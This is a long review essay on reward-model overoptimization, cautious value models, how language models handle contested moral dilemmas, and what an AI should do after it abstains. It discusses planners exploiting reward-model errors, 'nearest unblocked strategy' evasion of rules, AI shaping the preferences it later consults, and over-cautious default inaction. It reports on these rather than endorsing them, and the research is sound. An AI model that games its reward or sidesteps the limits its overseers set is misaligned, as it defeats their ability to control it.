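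In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they also mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. When they kept the best of up to 12,500 responses, the true score didn't fall with either the worst-case rule or the variance penalty. Final scores were up to about 30% better than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% better when they were noisy. With plain averaging, the true score still fell when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced the fall, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered its final score.

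These ensembles were learning to imitate another reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human preferences instead and got less encouraging results. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

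On a summarising task, a single large reward model picked summaries that beat the original system's in 85.3% of comparisons, as judged by a still larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. Penalising disagreement among the members made little difference compared with taking the plain average.

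Eisenstein and colleagues then found that roughly half of the chatbot's answers were lists after training against the ensemble, compared with about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but when it was for factual accuracy they became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so a penalty on disagreement could not have prevented them. The researchers think this happens because optimisation moves the responses far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

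Using an ensemble also brings back the problem of where to put zero. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between a model's scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of those scores doesn't change the model's predictions. But it can change which member of an ensemble gives the lowest score, and so change the worst-case estimate. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty in training that kept the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

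Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, and many later papers have tried to reduce it. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate uncertainty from a single trained reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers, and others that average the parameters of several models into one. Its own design merges several specialised parts into a single reward model. However, members with more in common are likely to share more errors, as the comparison between pretraining and fine-tuning suggests, and a merged model has no separate members whose disagreement can be measured.

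### How far the data let a search go

If disagreement doesn't reveal every error, a designer can limit the search itself. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the limit should depend on the amount of data. In their theory, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on KL divergence. A designer should therefore raise *K* in step with log *M*. A lower limit leaves gains unused, and a higher one risks optimising the reward model's errors.

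The formula implies that adding data makes search safer only very slowly. Doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The theory treats the responses' true rewards as independent draws from a bell curve, so the gain from finding the best response grows as slowly as the overestimate from picking the highest score.

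Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and smaller models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 95–99% of the variation in peak true reward, but for the smallest model, a formula with log *M* instead of the square root of *M* fitted about as well. They haven't yet tested the law with human preferences. Even if it holds for those, it describes average quality over ordinary prompts, and a limit that is right on average can still allow a disastrous plan that is close to ordinary behaviour.

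### Watering the cactus

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026) studies an agent that has to act where nobody judges the results. The agent is a simulated robot that waters plants in a room. It gains 1 point for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The robot sees its rewards only in the left half of the room and uses a learned reward model to predict them in the right half. When both halves held the same kind of plant, the robot watered correctly on both sides.

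The researchers then added cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus loses the robot a point, but it never observes that loss. It watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although its input distinguished them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call such failures overgeneralisation, and measure them by dividing the reward model's average squared error where rewards are hidden by its error where they are visible. The ratio was about 1 without cacti and over two billion with them. Predicting a gain of 1 when the truth is a loss of 1 gives a squared error of only 4, so the ratio was huge mostly because the model's error on the left was almost zero. Testing the model on held-out cases from the left would have revealed almost no problem.

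In a final experiment, the left half held ordinary plants and cacti, and the right half also held plants of new types. The researchers trained 500 reward models on the visible rewards. To make the robot cautious, they repeatedly drew ten of the models at random and adjusted its behaviour to raise either the average of the five lowest scores or the single lowest score.

This is another compromise between averaging and taking the worst case, and it works well for plans A and B. If we draw ten hypotheses according to their credences and keep the lowest score, plan A always gets 10, while plan B averages −95 because the second hypothesis appears in about 65% of these sets of ten. The planner therefore picks A. It still picks A if we add the far-fetched hypothesis with a credence of one in a thousand, which appears in only 1% of the sets and changes the averages to about 7 and −97.

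The ordinary robot watered one new type about four times per episode, more often than it watered the familiar plants on the left. This type's code was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus, and the researchers suggest that the reward model treated it as a "super-plant". The cautious robots watered it about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants 16–30% more often than the ordinary robot. For two other new types that the ordinary robot occasionally watered, the most cautious robot watered them 75% and 59% less often.

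The 500 models evidently disagreed about some of the new plants because they had different random starting points, and the robot could use that disagreement. But even the most cautious version watered the "super-plant" about three times in every four episodes. None of the robots ever watered the remaining two types. If those plants had needed water, they would have died, and no reward from the left half of the room could have corrected the mistake.

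## How language models handle contested moral cases

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, acts as a value model whenever someone asks it whether an act is wrong. Its answers often sound cautious, but "it depends" may only be a matter of style. Calibrated confidence is a stricter standard, and it is hard to check without known correct answers. Orthonormal's hope would also require confidence to fall where human judgement is unreliable. A model could add "it depends" even to an answer about labour camps. Another could predict survey results perfectly and still be confident about the white lie, where people's verdicts depend on the order of the questions.

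### Starting with clear cases

Early work mostly avoided contested cases. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Delphi, a 2021 system that judges everyday situations, was trained on ETHICS and three other collections of norms and stories, according to *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025). *DailyDilemmas* (2024) notes that both projects concentrated on scenarios with widely accepted answers. That makes the labels more trustworthy, but it gives a model few examples where it should have low confidence. A test made of similar scenarios also can't show whether the model's confidence drops on contested cases.

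Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) deliberately included hard cases in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their survey, MoralChoice, presents a choice between two actions in 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They put every scenario to 28 language models in six forms, combining three phrasings of the question with both orders of the actions. They sampled five answers to each form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones, and treated the share of answers favouring an action as the model's probability of choosing it.

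A model can split its answers evenly in two ways. It may waver between the actions whatever the question's form, or it may always choose the action listed first. Varying the form and measuring the entropy within each form as well as overall distinguishes these cases, as it did for the two question orders in the white-lie survey. Several small OpenAI models looked uncertain even about clear scenarios, but this comparison showed that they were mostly reacting to the order or phrasing.

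Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios, and most were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, which is roughly what a designer would want. But seven models, most of them large commercial ones, had an average entropy of 0.7 bits on the ambiguous scenarios, equivalent to choosing one action about 80% of the time. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to make the same choices. For example, all four favoured refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models firm leanings, which carried over to scenarios where people have no clear preference.

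Some commercial models in the survey initially refused to answer a small set of scenarios. They answered once the researchers told them not to reply that a language model can't answer moral questions. The survey therefore measured what models choose when they have to answer, which can be very different from what they do when a user asks for advice.

### Newer models are more decisive

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios. Most developers' newer models leaned more strongly than their older ones towards the action that follows the usual moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law".

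The researchers also asked 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. In 60% of these, between 30% and 70% of people chose to break the rule. For the GPT and Claude 4.5 models, at most 20% of the scenarios fell in that range. The models differed from people in more than their confidence in the popular answer. Sauter and Schirmer sorted each scenario into "break the rule", "follow the rule" or "ambiguous", and even the best model matched people's category for only 65% of scenarios.

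Two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, gave near-even answers about as often as people did, in 50–65% of the scenarios, but often in different ones. They matched the human category only 30–35% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among three categories. Claude 3 Haiku came closer, with near-even answers in half the scenarios and 45% agreement.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 1,618 real dilemmas from an advice forum on Reddit, with an average of 32 human judgements each. They put each dilemma to each of ten models as many times as people had judged it, then compared how often the model and the people called the behaviour acceptable. The shares were close when nearly everyone agreed. On the most disputed dilemmas, the average gap for GPT models was 34 percentage points. If people were evenly divided, a gap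 of that size would mean that the model called the behaviour acceptable either 84% or 16% of the time. The models usually leaned towards "acceptable".

A model that gives the same answer every time need not be more certain than a group of people who each answered once and disagreed, because each person might also give the same answer every time. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) responds to this objection by arguing that many users will consult the same system, so it matters whether the spread of its answers matches the spread in the population. This is a good reason to measure the spread, but the spread still doesn't measure the model's confidence.

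Dickerson and colleagues therefore gave models an explicit way to be indecisive. In their scenarios, two patients need the only available kidney, and the model can choose either patient or flip a coin. People used the coin in nearly all the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped it more often than the other models, but much less often than people. The researchers tried replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney", "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Some models became a little more indecisive, but indecision remained rare.

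The models were decisive even in cases chosen to test how stable people's preferences are. When one patient was better placed in every respect, typically more than 90% of people agreed on whom to choose, and the models agreed with them. When the considerations conflicted, people disagreed, but most models repeatedly chose the patient most people had rejected. For example, the models gave less weight than people did to waiting time and more to expected years of life. The proposal is meant to prevent such firm verdicts where human preferences are contested.

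### Agreement between models

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Each model's verdict varied across three repetitions on at most seven scenarios, but the five models disagreed with one another on 21. These included versions of Footbridge, harmless taboo violations, and torture to find a ticking bomb. Philosophers also dispute most of these cases.

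For those 21 scenarios, an average of 5.4 out of ten pairs of models agreed when the models answered without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed when they answered with it. The increase is suggestive, but Madur warns that it wouldn't be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. Reasoning also led the models to disagree about four of the 79 scenarios on which they had been unanimous.

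A designer could have a value model abstain when different developers' models disagree, which takes little effort to check. As with ensembles of reward models, this can't detect an error that all the models share. For instance, all five models approved of diverting the trolley in Switch. In the sample answers that Madur prints, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated their confidence at 5 out of 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its at 3. Most people also approve, but their verdicts on Switch depend heavily on whether they have just read Footbridge, and the high confidence ratings don't reflect that instability. Madur adds that the classic cases are almost certainly in the models' training data, so the models may be repeating the answer that philosophers usually give.

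### What makes a verdict change

Small changes in wording have little effect on recent models. Madur included ten pairs of scenarios with the same meaning but different wording, and each model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tried larger changes. They took 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used and asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault. They then made changes meant to leave the moral conflict alone:

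| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None, only asking again | 8.3% |
| Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a persuasive remark, such as "everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for an explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
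| Giving only the dilemma, with no instructions | 55.0% |

The figures for the last three changes come from a sample of 100 dilemmas, and the researchers used another language model to extract verdicts from the free-form answers. Human annotators often disagreed about which verdict an answer implied, so some of the 55% is probably measurement error. But moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt adds no moral information.

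Repeating a question gives some indication of whether rewording it will change a model's verdict. The predicted chance of a change was 15–25% when a model nearly always repeated its verdict, and 35–55% when its answers were noticeably mixed. Still, a model can be consistent under repetition and very sensitive to how the question is set up. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of dilemmas, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts.

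Decisive models can also be easy to pressure into changing their answers. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) describes nine models under such pressure. On factual questions, they were 1.58 times as responsive to correction as to pressure in the wrong direction. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04, so the direction made almost no difference. Ambiguity wasn't the main reason, because the ratio was 0.94 on moral questions where at least seven of the nine models had originally agreed.

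Reasoning has mixed effects on the consistency of models' verdicts. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured several biases caused by how a yes-or-no question is asked. In Claude Opus 5, one of these biases shrank from −0.32 with reasoning off to 0.02 at the maximum reasoning setting. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models designed to reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall. The written reasoning was more informative than the verdict. Verdicts agreed across three ways of asking 38% of the time when the models rechecked their conclusions under all three, compared with 76% when they never rechecked. A system could treat rechecking as a sign of doubt and abstain.

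### Hedges, refusals and stated confidence

How often a model withholds judgement depends heavily on the prompt. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 21% of answers contained no verdict when the model received only the dilemma. With instructions to give a verdict, the share was between 0.2% and 2%. A test that requires a verdict can therefore make a model look much less willing to abstain than it is in ordinary conversation.

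But caution alone doesn't explain the free-form answers, which blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% under the standard instructions. Much of the difference came from supportive remarks and practical advice. A model that avoids telling users they behaved badly will often withhold a verdict, even when almost everyone would agree that the user was wrong.

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' answers frequently began with the caveat that moral dilemmas have no universally accepted solution and that context might change the judgement. If nearly every answer about a dilemma includes this caveat, it can't help a user identify the doubtful cases.

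van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured wording by counting confident words such as "clearly" and subtracting tentative ones such as "perhaps". Retelling a dilemma in the third person changed 27% of the verdicts, but it made the wording slightly more confident, by about one word in 1,200. Few readers would notice so small a shift, and it went in the wrong direction.

A model's numerical confidence rating can be hard to interpret. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a small model from Meta answered several trolley problems by saying that there was no one right answer, and then rated its confidence at 8 out of 10. The 8 could mean confidence that the question has no right answer, that one action is better, or that the reply was a good one. A planner that treated it as an 80% chance that the act is permissible would be misusing it.

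A language model's stated confidence is unreliable even on questions with right answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Gemma 4 31B's stated confidence distinguished questions it would answer from questions it would decline with an AUROC of up to 0.94, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. A measure based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words was better at telling right answers from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.66.

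For moral questions, researchers also have to decide which answers count as correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asks models to rate how likely each answer is to be correct, using ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This rating makes sense for a multiple-choice test with an answer key. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses human consensus as the answer key for its moral task. One question asks whether it is more moral for a girl to tell a classmate that she looks as if she has gained weight or for a teenager to stare at a disfigured woman. A model calibrated on such questions has learned only how often its answers match the consensus.

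*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) models how annotators disagree about the moral values in a text, rather than assuming a single correct label. This is a fairer test of whether a model understands people, though it doesn't show whether those people's judgements are right.

### What training rewards

Language models are usually scored by giving 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "don't know", which helps explain why they are so decisive. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small *p* is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that use it, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. Selective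 classification makes abstention worthwhile by penalising errors, which this scoring does not do.

The incentive to guess also applies to moral questions if the score depends on matching a person's verdict. Suppose 55% of people call an act acceptable and 45% don't. A model that always says "acceptable" matches a randomly chosen person 55% of the time. A model that says "acceptable" 55% of the time and "unacceptable" 45% of the time matches 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), and one that says people are divided gets no points. Training on this score therefore teaches a model to be decisive where people disagree, even though all the labels are honest.

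*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should at least sometimes decline to answer. Some questions had unknown answers, false premises or missing details, and others depended on subjective interpretation. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. These results predate the current generation of models, but they show that a model can get better at solving problems while getting worse at recognising which ones it can't solve.

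Language models may already contain some of the information they need to recognise when they should not be confident. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to abstain when it isn't. This is encouraging for mathematics, because training could teach a model to act on that representation. In contested moral cases, a similar signal would probably reflect what people have written about a dilemma, so it might identify famous controversies but miss everyday cases such as white lies.

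Developers have also published documents that set out how they want their models to behave. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) drew 16 classes of values from two of them, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. A list of values doesn't determine what a model should do when two of them conflict, so the researchers wrote dilemmas to find out which values the models put first. The answers show a model's priorities, but a model can have firm priorities without good reason to be confident in them.

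### Training models to report doubt

A designer can reward accurate confidence directly, for example by having the model state a probability *q* that a person will call the act acceptable and penalising it by the squared difference between *q* and the person's answer, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the true share of people who say yes. If that share is 55%, stating 0.55 has an average penalty of about 0.25, and stating 1 has an average penalty of 0.45.

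Other parts of training can work against this. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs less varied, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that calibration usually got worse as variety fell. Adding a reward for varied outputs reduced both problems. But a model with varied outputs can still be uncertain about the wrong scenarios, as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B were.

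The closest attempts on moral questions train models on human choices. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024) used choices about ambiguous scenarios. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on decisions by 132 people about who should get a kidney, using 30 decisions from each person for training and ten for testing. People could choose a patient or flip a coin. None of the models flipped the coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they flipped it often, and the best model's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 45% to 66%. But more than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models failed to flip the coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped it.

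That result looks worse than it is, because the models were told about the patients but not about the person deciding. Suppose everybody flips the coin in a random 30% of cases and a model does the same. Then 70% of the model's coin flips will fall where the person chose a patient, and it will miss 70% of the person's coin flips, even though its overall rate matches theirs. A fairer test would compare how often the model flips the coin in each case with how often people do.

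Training without human answers raises a different problem, because a reward for consistent argument does not require a model to report doubt. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) took dilemmas from classic literature and used a logic program to check that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The researchers kept 156 dilemmas and paired each with five ethical theories to make 780 training prompts. Models learned to argue about these dilemmas using rewards they generated themselves. They ended up "decisive but pliable", even though every dilemma involved a real conflict and doubt was justified.

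To make the model's confidence track the reliability of human judgement, the designer would have to score it on something other than people's first answers. The designer could repeat the survey with the questions in a different order, then use the same squared penalty to train the model to predict whether a verdict changes. The model could then learn that people's approval of the white lie depends on the order of the questions.

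## What should happen after the model abstains

Suppose a planner proposes to breed willing servants, and the value model returns "don't know", as its designer hoped. The planner can then ask a person, do nothing, find a plan that avoids the question, or look for a better way to answer it. Each of these options works poorly in some of the cases that make a model abstain.

### Asking a person

Asking a person for a verdict works well when the model abstains because it lacks information, but badly when it abstains because people's judgements are unreliable. Another person's verdict on the white lie will depend on which question that person has just answered, and retraining on it would make the model confident without good reason.

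Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended asking the person in the comments on Armstrong's forum post *General alignment plus human values*. He wanted an AI to act like a well-motivated personal assistant, truthfully setting out the options and their consequences and letting the person choose. If the assistant predicted that the answer would depend on the order of the questions, it would ask how the person would like to be asked. If that didn't help, it would pick at random or take an average, and if there was no time to ask, it would make its best guess. For the white lie, averaging over both orders would summarise people's answers better than either order alone, but it wouldn't show that the lie is acceptable.

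Wei Dai, another participant, worried about how AI systems that argue well would affect people's judgement. In one of his examples, a friend sends you a new moral argument about a decision you are about to make, but a hostile AI may have manipulated the friend. Some people who read such messages will be manipulated too, but those who discard them cut themselves off from everyone else's moral thinking. Shah hoped that your own AI would notice that the argument was one-sided and offer counterarguments. Dai replied that bad counterarguments can also persuade people.

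The same problem affects the model's own questions, since whoever words a question can influence the answer. One participant suggested that the AI should be able to ask only by pressing a button that sends people a record of its internal data. They would examine the record with interpretability tools, which help people understand what a network is computing, and then adjust the AI's motivation. This would make leading questions harder to ask, but the people reading the record would still have to judge the bred servant's case.

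The designer also has to decide when to ask. Armstrong gives the example of a rich person who says they would save money if they were poor, but would in fact spend it. Their preferences after becoming poor might depend on whether the cause was a medical bill, alcoholism or a bad investment. An AI that can influence the cause can influence the answer it later receives. The planner therefore shouldn't count approval of bred servants if its own plan would produce that approval.

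### Doing nothing

Another contributor to the thread wanted an AI facing a trolley problem to conclude that neither option is clearly acceptable, do nothing, and leave the decision to its supervisor. The AI would compare each plan with a list of bad things, such as causing destruction or displeasing the supervisor, and could carry out the plan only if it matched each item by less than 1%. Doing nothing would always be allowed, so people would have to keep the AI away from jobs where delay is dangerous, such as driving a car or running an electricity grid.

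Doing nothing also has moral effects. In Switch, most people think diverting the trolley is acceptable, but an AI that abstains lets five people die, just as it would if it condemned diverting the trolley. The kidney case is worse, because an unused kidney soon becomes useless and neither patient gets it. People disagree about which patient should have it, but hardly anyone would prefer to waste it. A model can therefore be unsure which of two actions is better and still be confident that both are better than inaction. The designer should have the model compare each action with doing nothing, so that the planner can flip a coin between the two patients.

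It isn't always clear what doing nothing means, either. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation has hardly left the patient alone.

A strict list can also block most harmless plans. Suppose it has 100 items, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless plan. Only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of harmless plans would pass. The contributor expected this kind of paralysis and wanted the AI to look for evidence that a rejected plan is acceptable, probably by asking its supervisor.

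The more an AI can foresee, the harder it is to treat its inaction as neutral. One commenter imagined an AI working out that running a fan for a few minutes could make an apple fall from a table, but only by subtly steering a hurricane. Such an AI would presumably also know where the hurricane will go if the fan stays off. People leave these effects to luck because they can't predict them. Armstrong replied that people are mostly indifferent to changes that preserve the general pattern, such as the same weather arriving six days later. That seems right for ordinary weather, but not for a hurricane that could hit either of two cities.

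### Avoiding the situation

Armstrong's rule in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* is to avoid such questions. When the usual connotations of a strong preference no longer occur together, the situation gets an automatic penalty, so the planner treats it as bad, "initially at least". The penalty is needed because preferences usually become weaker in these situations. For instance, once slavery no longer implies misery, the remaining objection may be so weak that a small benefit outweighs it.

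Suppose housework done by robots without feelings scores 10, and housework done by bred servants scores 12, even after the model subtracts the weakened objection. A penalty of 5 lowers the servants' score to 7, so the planner chooses robots. Other preferences can outweigh the penalty. If people found, on reflection, a reason for having the servants worth another 4 points, the servants' score would rise to 11 and the planner would choose them. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty. Without the extra 4 points, a penalty of 1 would still leave the servants ahead, 11 to 10.

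The rule penalises moral ambiguity, but not novelty itself. For example, it does not penalise a world full of spaceships where ordinary morality still applies. This is an advantage over excluding everything unfamiliar, but the model still has to detect when connotations that usually occur together no longer do.

Armstrong admits that the rule adds status quo bias, a preference for how things already are. He also admits that it may override what a person currently wants, because the designer imposes the penalty whether or not the person shares it. He defends the penalty as only a starting point. For example, he says that many of the old connotations of sexuality no longer hold, and that people who want their considered views to count may well accept the result. He also thinks prudence matters more when we are working out our values than when we are acting on them.

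One commenter tested this defence with the reversal heuristic, which checks for status quo bias by imagining that the change has already happened. Suppose people already lived in a world where everyone was happier and nobody's desires conflicted, but nobody could conceive of liberty. Should they change to a world like ours? If we would advise against changing in either direction, we may just be favouring whatever exists. The commenter ended up thinking the cases were ambiguous and some status quo bias was justified.

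Armstrong answered that we might not want to change willing servants who already exist, but could still prefer that nobody create such servants. These positions are consistent because only changing existing servants overrides a servant's wishes. Another commenter compared creating servants to brainwashing someone into becoming a willing slave, which most people would want to undo. Armstrong saw a difference, because the victim had wishes about their own future before the brainwashing, and undoing it would partly satisfy those wishes. The commenter pointed out that people also have wishes about their descendants and other beings, and asked why those should count for less.

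Another worry was that the rule would allow only changes that leave nobody worse off. Armstrong replied that the rule sets the moral starting point, and that trade-offs between people are acceptable after that. He gives current values special status because he is trying to work out what people actually value.

This reply is least convincing when the starting point is bad. Citizens of ancient Athens would have seen the abolition of slavery as separating many things that normally went together, such as being free and having political rights. Armstrong's rule might well have penalised abolition, and the slaves would have suffered during the delay. The rule lets reflection remove the penalty, but Aristotle reflected on slavery and still defended it.

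Another commenter gave a better defence, which doesn't assume that the present is good. A planner will seek out whatever the model overrates, but if the model underrates something, the planner only misses an opportunity. The model should therefore guess low when in doubt. On this view the penalty follows from the model's uncertainty, so it should shrink as people learn more, and it would apply to familiar institutions too if the model were unsure about them.

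### Staying in familiar territory

Armstrong's rule requires the planner to recognise situations in which human values become ambiguous. In *General alignment plus human values*, he argues that a powerful AI can't do this without already understanding a great deal about those values. The AI can't avoid affecting the world, and which effects count as large or dangerous depends on what people care about. Suppose its work slightly unbalances the Earth, which will noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace far less mass, so an AI that only tried to minimise physical change might do it to correct the imbalance.

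Shah agreed that a safe AI would need some information about human values, but thought this was a weak conclusion because even GPT-3, an early large language model, contained a great deal of it. He saw no reason why an AI would also need to understand exotic philosophical cases.

The contributor who wanted inaction as the default proposed, more specifically, that an AI could watch many videos to form a concept of behaviour that people widely regard as uncontroversial. The designer would then have to give the AI the goal of staying within that concept, which takes about the same effort however complicated the norms are. Such an AI could make someone a cup of tea without knowing that person's views on every edge case. Armstrong thought that even making tea requires knowing so much about acceptable trade-offs that the AI would have little left to learn.

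The contributor has the better argument about tea. An AI can recognise that people would find breeding willing servants controversial without knowing whether it is wrong, and that recognition is all it needs to stay in familiar territory. It would still inherit its society's errors, as an AI trained in ancient Athens would have inherited the Athenians' approval of the slave market.

Another participant thought it might also be easier to recognise a morally neutral effect than an improvement. Armstrong replied that a neutral act often combines good and bad effects, so the AI has to know how to weigh them.

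A more serious worry is that the concept might fail when an AI searches for plans that satisfy it. In *Low impact*, a discussion of how to build AI that changes little in the world, one contributor doubts that designers can teach an AI the category of everything it should avoid. The concept would have to be simple enough to train, leave room for very important actions, and not fail in strange edge cases under strong optimisation. A commenter under Armstrong's post made a similar point about lists of acceptability criteria. If an AI searches for plans that just satisfy the list, it will find plans that violate criteria nobody wrote down. The commenter concluded that the criteria are useful only if the AI gets its ideas another way, for example by imitating plans that people make.

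*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motivations need not resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs that the AI actually receives. This is less demanding than requiring the AI to have a correct concept of everything it should avoid. But it leaves open the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which an AI that is forbidden one plan finds the most similar plan that its rules permit.

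Armstrong's hardest case has no familiar option. An AI knows that its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and that either design will put the world in an unfamiliar situation. The AI can't avoid the choice by doing nothing if that also leads to one of the designs. Penalizing both designs equally doesn't help either. If they score 12 and 10, a penalty of 5 reduces the scores to 7 and 5, and the planner still chooses the first. The choice then depends entirely on the weak preferences that the penalty was supposed to limit.

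Shah again answered that the AI should tell people about both designs and help them choose. The other contributor would have the AI treat both designs as unacceptable until people had examined the plan. Either response is better than letting the planner pick the design with the higher score, because people may be able to delay or choose a design they can withdraw later. But if the decision can't wait, someone has to rank two unfamiliar futures. Armstrong is right about this case, even if his critics are right about the tea example. How often such cases arise depends largely on how much power people give the AI and how quickly its work changes the world.

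### Deciding how to decide

The 2015 respondent wanted a model to be confident about how to decide questions whose answers are uncertain. For example, the respondent might have no idea whether some strange utopia would be good, but could still judge that thinking about it for longer is likely to be better. A model could learn the principles behind such judgements. The respondent also wanted a mathematical toy model of people who believe one thing but trust a procedure that would lead to the opposite conclusion.

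A simple version is possible. Suppose people lean towards accepting bred servants, but also trust a year of reflection with all the relevant facts and the best arguments on both sides. They think there is a 90% chance that reflection works, in which case its verdict is right 90% of the time. Otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. Whichever verdict it reaches, the probability that it is right is

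0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

Now suppose the model is 80% sure that reflection would lead people to reject the plan. If their first answer adds no further evidence, the probability that the plan is wrong is

0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.72.

The model should therefore give people's first answer a probability below 0.5, because of a procedure that those same people trust. If it can't predict the result of the reflection, the probability is 0.5, however good the procedure is. The model can then be confident that people should reflect but completely unsure what they will conclude. The planner can recommend the reflection and wait for the result, but it needs a safe option for the year in between.

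This is useful only if people judge procedures more reliably than cases. There is some reason to think they do, because procedures have a track record on questions with checkable answers. For example, people have seen hurried decisions go wrong in medicine and engineering. People who disagree about a verdict can also agree on how to reach one. Two people with opposite views on abortion may both think a court should hear both sides.

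But the track record may not carry over to ethics. Brief reflection didn't make the philosophers' verdicts steadier, though a year of it might. People with a stake in the verdict may also choose a procedure that protects it. For example, Athenian citizens might have trusted a long public debate about slavery, but they would have excluded the slaves from it.

Procedures have edge cases too. Armstrong mentions a plan to have an AI work out what good philosophers would conclude if they thought for a thousand years. Thinking for longer usually means sleeping on a decision and talking to the people it affects. A thousand years of thought might lack everything that usually makes longer thinking helpful, and nobody has seen how such reflection turns out.

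Some people may also want a procedure that stops them from changing their minds. Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make them more faithful to a religion or a cause. Shah wasn't very worried as long as the vast majority didn't do this. Dai thought it might spread, because people would gain status in their groups by doing it and others would copy them.

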